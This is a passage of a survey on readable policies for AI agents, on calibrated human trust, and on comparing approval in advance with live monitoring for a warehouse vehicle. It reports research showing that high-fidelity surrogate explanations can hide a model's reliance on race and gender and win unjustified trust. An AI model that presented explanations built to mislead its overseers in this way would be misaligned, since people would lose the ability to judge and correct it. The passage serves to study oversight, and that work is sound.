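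Predictability can help people decide how much to trust an agent. According to Lee and See, people base their trust on what a machine does, how it works and why it was built. A readable policy provides information about how the agent works. Lee and See also report that a permanent fault lowers trust until operators understand it and learn to work around it.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) ties trust more closely to prediction. In its account, a person who trusts a model accepts a risk and believes that the model will keep to a "contract", a specific behaviour such as never entering lava. The purpose of trust is to anticipate whether the model will do so. The paper describes a classifier that is no more accurate than a coin toss. If an explanation shows which cases the classifier tends to get right, users can rely on it in those cases,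 although its accuracy has not changed.

An agent can therefore be predictable and still act badly. If the three-rule tree controls the agent on the frozen lake, a reader should rely on the prediction that the agent will step from square 1 towards a hole, and keep it away from that square. Jacovi and colleagues call distrust warranted when it comes from the model's actual shortcomings.

They also warn against using simulatability as the only test of trust, because people may predict a model correctly for reasons that don't hold in other situations. Instead, they suggest measuring people's trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring it again. If trust does not change, it probably does not depend on what the model can do.

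### Whether reading a model helps people catch its mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this with apartment prices instead of agents. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated prices with the help of a linear formula. Some saw the formula and others saw only its output. The formula used either two or eight features of the apartment, but all versions gave the same predictions for ordinary apartments.

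In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the two-feature formula guessed the predictions best, but they followed them no more closely than those who saw only the output of the eight-feature formula. Both groups would have done better on average by copying the model. The two-feature group reported slightly more confidence in the model, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, so a questionnaire would have detected a difference in trust that did not affect reliance.

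The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was much too high. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who could not. A second experiment with lower prices had the same result. In the third, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. It returned in the fourth experiment, except among participants who were warned that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula's details distracted people from the apartment.

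However, the researchers had used the formula to design that apartment, and the formula made it obvious that extra bathrooms would inflate the price. Marton and colleagues also found their agent's fault by reading its tree before they tested the agent. Reading a policy seems more useful for finding faults beforehand than for catching them while the agent is running. A supervisor may benefit more from a warning about unusual states than from seeing the tree on screen, though participants in the apartment experiments neither used a tree nor supervised an agent.

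### High fidelity and unjustified trust

A surrogate can also predict a model well and still mislead people about how the model works. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built a set of rules that used race and gender to predict whether defendants would flee or commit another crime if released on bail. Three surrogates matched the rules' predictions in 97% to 99% of cases but differed in the information they used. The researchers then showed each of 41 law students either the actual rules or one surrogate, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

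| What the students saw | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|
| The actual rules | 9.1% |
| Surrogate with race, gender and relevant criminal history | 10% |
| Surrogate without any of these | 70% |
| Surrogate with the criminal history but not race or gender | 88% |

The groups had only about ten people each, but the differences are large. The surrogates that omitted race and gender could be so accurate because other facts about a defendant are correlated with race and gender.

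Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that a surrogate with perfect fidelity can still rely on different inputs from the model it imitates. In their example, two measurements are always equal. The model uses the second and the surrogate uses the first, so they agree in every case that occurs. The same can happen with an agent, such as the Pong player that followed the opponent's paddle. A surrogate that used the ball's position instead would predict that agent well in ordinary games but fail once the opponent stood still. To find out which input the agent uses, engineers have to test it in states where the two inputs differ.

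In a small follow-up, six other students could ask for different surrogates of the bail model, including one organised by race and gender. Only one was willing to deploy the model. Letting people question a model may therefore protect them better than giving them a single accurate summary, but six students are too few to establish this.

### Working with a readable agent

Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, tested readable policies in a cooking game. Fifty people each played four rounds with an agent in each of two kitchens. There were five conditions, with ten people in each:

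- The agent used a tree, which the person could see and edit between rounds.
- The agent retrained its tree between rounds and showed the new one.
- The agent used a fixed tree, which the person could see.
- The agent used the same fixed tree, but the person could not see it.
- The agent used a neural network.

Teams scored no higher when people could see the fixed tree than when the same tree was hidden. This comparison is the study's fairest test of readability because the agents were identical, but with groups of ten, a moderate benefit could easily go undetected. The trees also had only two or three leaves, so people may have worked out how the agent behaved just by playing with it. In the second kitchen, people who could edit the tree scored significantly higher than those who could only look at it.

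Teams with the neural network scored highest overall. The network was already the stronger player, having scored 403 with simulated partners in the first kitchen, compared with the tree's 315, and 295 in the second, compared with 171. In the second kitchen, people also trusted the network more than the hidden tree or the one that retrained itself. Their trust seems to have depended more on how well the agent played than on whether they could read its policy.

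Fernandes and Sardinha (2026), in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, used the same game with an agent that announced its current subtask, such as fetching an onion. Among 38 participants, neither written nor spoken announcements significantly improved performance, and spoken ones weakened people's sense of partnership with the agent. The agent chooses its subtask again at every step, so it may already have switched by the time a person acts on an announcement.

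Fernandes and Sardinha measured performance and ratings, but not whether people relied on the agent at the right times. Other work from 2026 has the same gap. In the "trust calibration" task in *ReShap*, people rate clips of gameplay on a five-point scale, and the expert study in *CausalXRL* was too small for statistical comparisons.

### Judging an agent after an update

In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) measured reliance with a choice that affected participants' pay. Their agent collected coloured balls on a grid and had to avoid lava. In each of five rounds, a participant watched the agent and corrected its moves. The system then proposed the pre-trained policy that best matched all the corrections so far. Participants knew that an update could make the agent worse. Most of them watched the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. The researchers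 varied the board used in this demonstration.

When an update made the agent worse across 18 test boards, people who saw the policies on the board they had just corrected made the right choice 42.0% of the time. People who saw a board where the two policies' scores differed most were right 72.7% of the time. Both groups were about equally satisfied with the demonstrations, so asking people how satisfied they were would not have shown which kind worked better.

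At the end, participants could play one more game themselves or let the agent play, with a bonus that depended on the score. Among those who had seen the most contrasting boards, people who let the agent play had significantly better agents than people who played themselves. No other group showed this difference, which is direct evidence that the demonstrations improved calibration. The evidence that they increased reliance overall is weaker. More people in that group let the agent play, but the difference was significant only compared with people who had seen random boards.

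Although no participant saw a tree or a program, the results suggest that a retrained agent could be checked by showing people the situations in which its behaviour has changed most. However, the system needed a reliable score for each policy to choose the boards, and an engineer may not have one when the task's reward is hard to specify.

### Three ways to deploy a readable policy

An engineer can run the readable policy itself, run the original network and use a surrogate to forecast it, or let the network choose only among the actions in a forecast tree. Each option justifies a different kind of reliance:

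| | Run the readable policy | Forecast the network with a surrogate | Limit the network to the forecast tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a reader can rely on | The action they read from the policy, if they read it correctly | The forecast, as often as it was right in similar states | The agent will not take an unlisted action before the tree ends |
| What to measure | Return, safety and reading accuracy | Agreement for each action, people's accuracy and, for long forecasts, fidelity over whole runs | Return lost, accuracy of the probabilities and how often the agent reaches the end of the tree |
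| After retraining | Read and test the new policy | Fit a new surrogate and repeat all the measurements | Build new trees from the new network and repeat the tests |
| In unfamiliar states | The action is still readable but may be bad | The accuracy of the forecast is unknown | All the listed actions may be bad |

Running the readable policy gives the strongest basis for prediction, but it can lower or raise performance. The trees in the cooking game performed much worse than the network, while Dmitruka and Freivalds' tree ran the power grid better than the network it copied.

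If the network runs the agent, software can often show its next action exactly by running the network on the current state. A surrogate is more useful for states that have not occurred yet, or for people without access to the network. Engineers with access can also compare the surrogate with the network at every step during operation. This measures how often they agree in the states that actually arise, and a sudden fall in agreement can indicate that conditions have changed. Jacovi and colleagues regard data from actual use as the most representative evidence, but note that testers cannot control which cases it includes. Rare dangers therefore still need separate tests.

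Mern and colleagues limited the network to the actions in the forecast tree in their experiments. This guarantees that the list of possible actions is reliable, but it can be dangerous if the simulator left something out. Suppose a car's forecast tree lists only "drive on" and "change lane" because no pedestrian appeared in the simulated runs. If a pedestrian steps into the road, the car is not allowed to brake. Engineers can make braking available at all times, but then a reader can never rule out braking.

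### A choice between approval and monitoring

Suppose a network drives a vehicle around a warehouse. The manufacturer supplies a surrogate tree but no way to query the network. At each junction, a supervisor can read the tree and approve or block the next move. The supervisor can instead let the vehicle drive and press a stop button if it does something dangerous.

A test covers 10,000 junctions. At 100 of them, the network drives out in front of a forklift. The results are as follows:

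- Action agreement is 97%, so the tree and the network disagree at 300 junctions.
- Agreement on the dangerous action is 80%, so the tree predicts 80 of the 100 cases.
- The tree also predicts the dangerous action at 180 junctions where the network does something harmless.
- Supervisors recognise 90% of the tree's danger predictions, and misread 1% of its other predictions as dangerous.

If supervisors misread the tree equally often whether it is right or wrong, approval in advance prevents 0.9 × 80 = 72 dangerous moves and misses 28. It also blocks about 259 harmless moves, 162 because of the tree's false alarms and 97 because of misreadings. Readers could not tell from the 97% agreement or the 90% reading accuracy that more than a quarter of the dangerous moves get through.

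Assume that a missed dangerous move costs $500 on average and a needless stop costs $20. Assume also that a supervisor stops 75% of the dangerous moves in time when watching one vehicle and 40% when watching several, and makes 50 needless stops in either case.

| Method | Dangerous moves missed | Needless stops | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval in advance | 28 | 259 | $19,180 |
| Monitoring one vehicle | 25 | 50 | $13,500 |
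| Monitoring several vehicles | 60 | 50 | $31,000 |

Monitoring is cheaper than approval if the supervisor can stop more than about 64% of the dangerous moves in time. This threshold is uncertain because the 80% agreement comes from only 100 dangerous junctions. If those are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the agreement is roughly 71% to 87%, which puts the threshold between 56% and 70%. The warehouse should therefore choose monitoring for one vehicle and approval for several. If supervisors stopped 60% of the dangerous moves, which is within the threshold's range, the warehouse would need to test more dangerous junctions before choosing.

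The supervisor's workload matters because people are poor at watching reliable machines while doing something else. Lee and See describe experiments in which people detected almost every failure when monitoring was their only task, but missed many when they had other tasks. Experienced pilots had the same problem. In one experiment, people were better at detecting failures after doing the task by hand for ten minutes.

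Approval also takes time at every junction. It saves $11,820 over 10,000 junctions compared with monitoring several vehicles, so it is worthwhile only if the extra waiting and labour cost less than about $1.18 per junction. Software could instead apply the tree and block every move that the tree predicts to be dangerous. This would remove the reading mistakes, leaving 20 missed dangerous moves and 180 needless stops. The total cost would be $13,600, almost as little as monitoring one vehicle. The supervisor could then spend the time on junctions unlike those in the test, where the tree's predictions are least reliable.

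After the manufacturer retrains the network, the warehouse has to repeat the test, because the new network may be dangerous at different junctions. If a missed move could injure someone, even 20 in 10,000 would probably be too many, and the vehicle would need a verified component that overrides the network.
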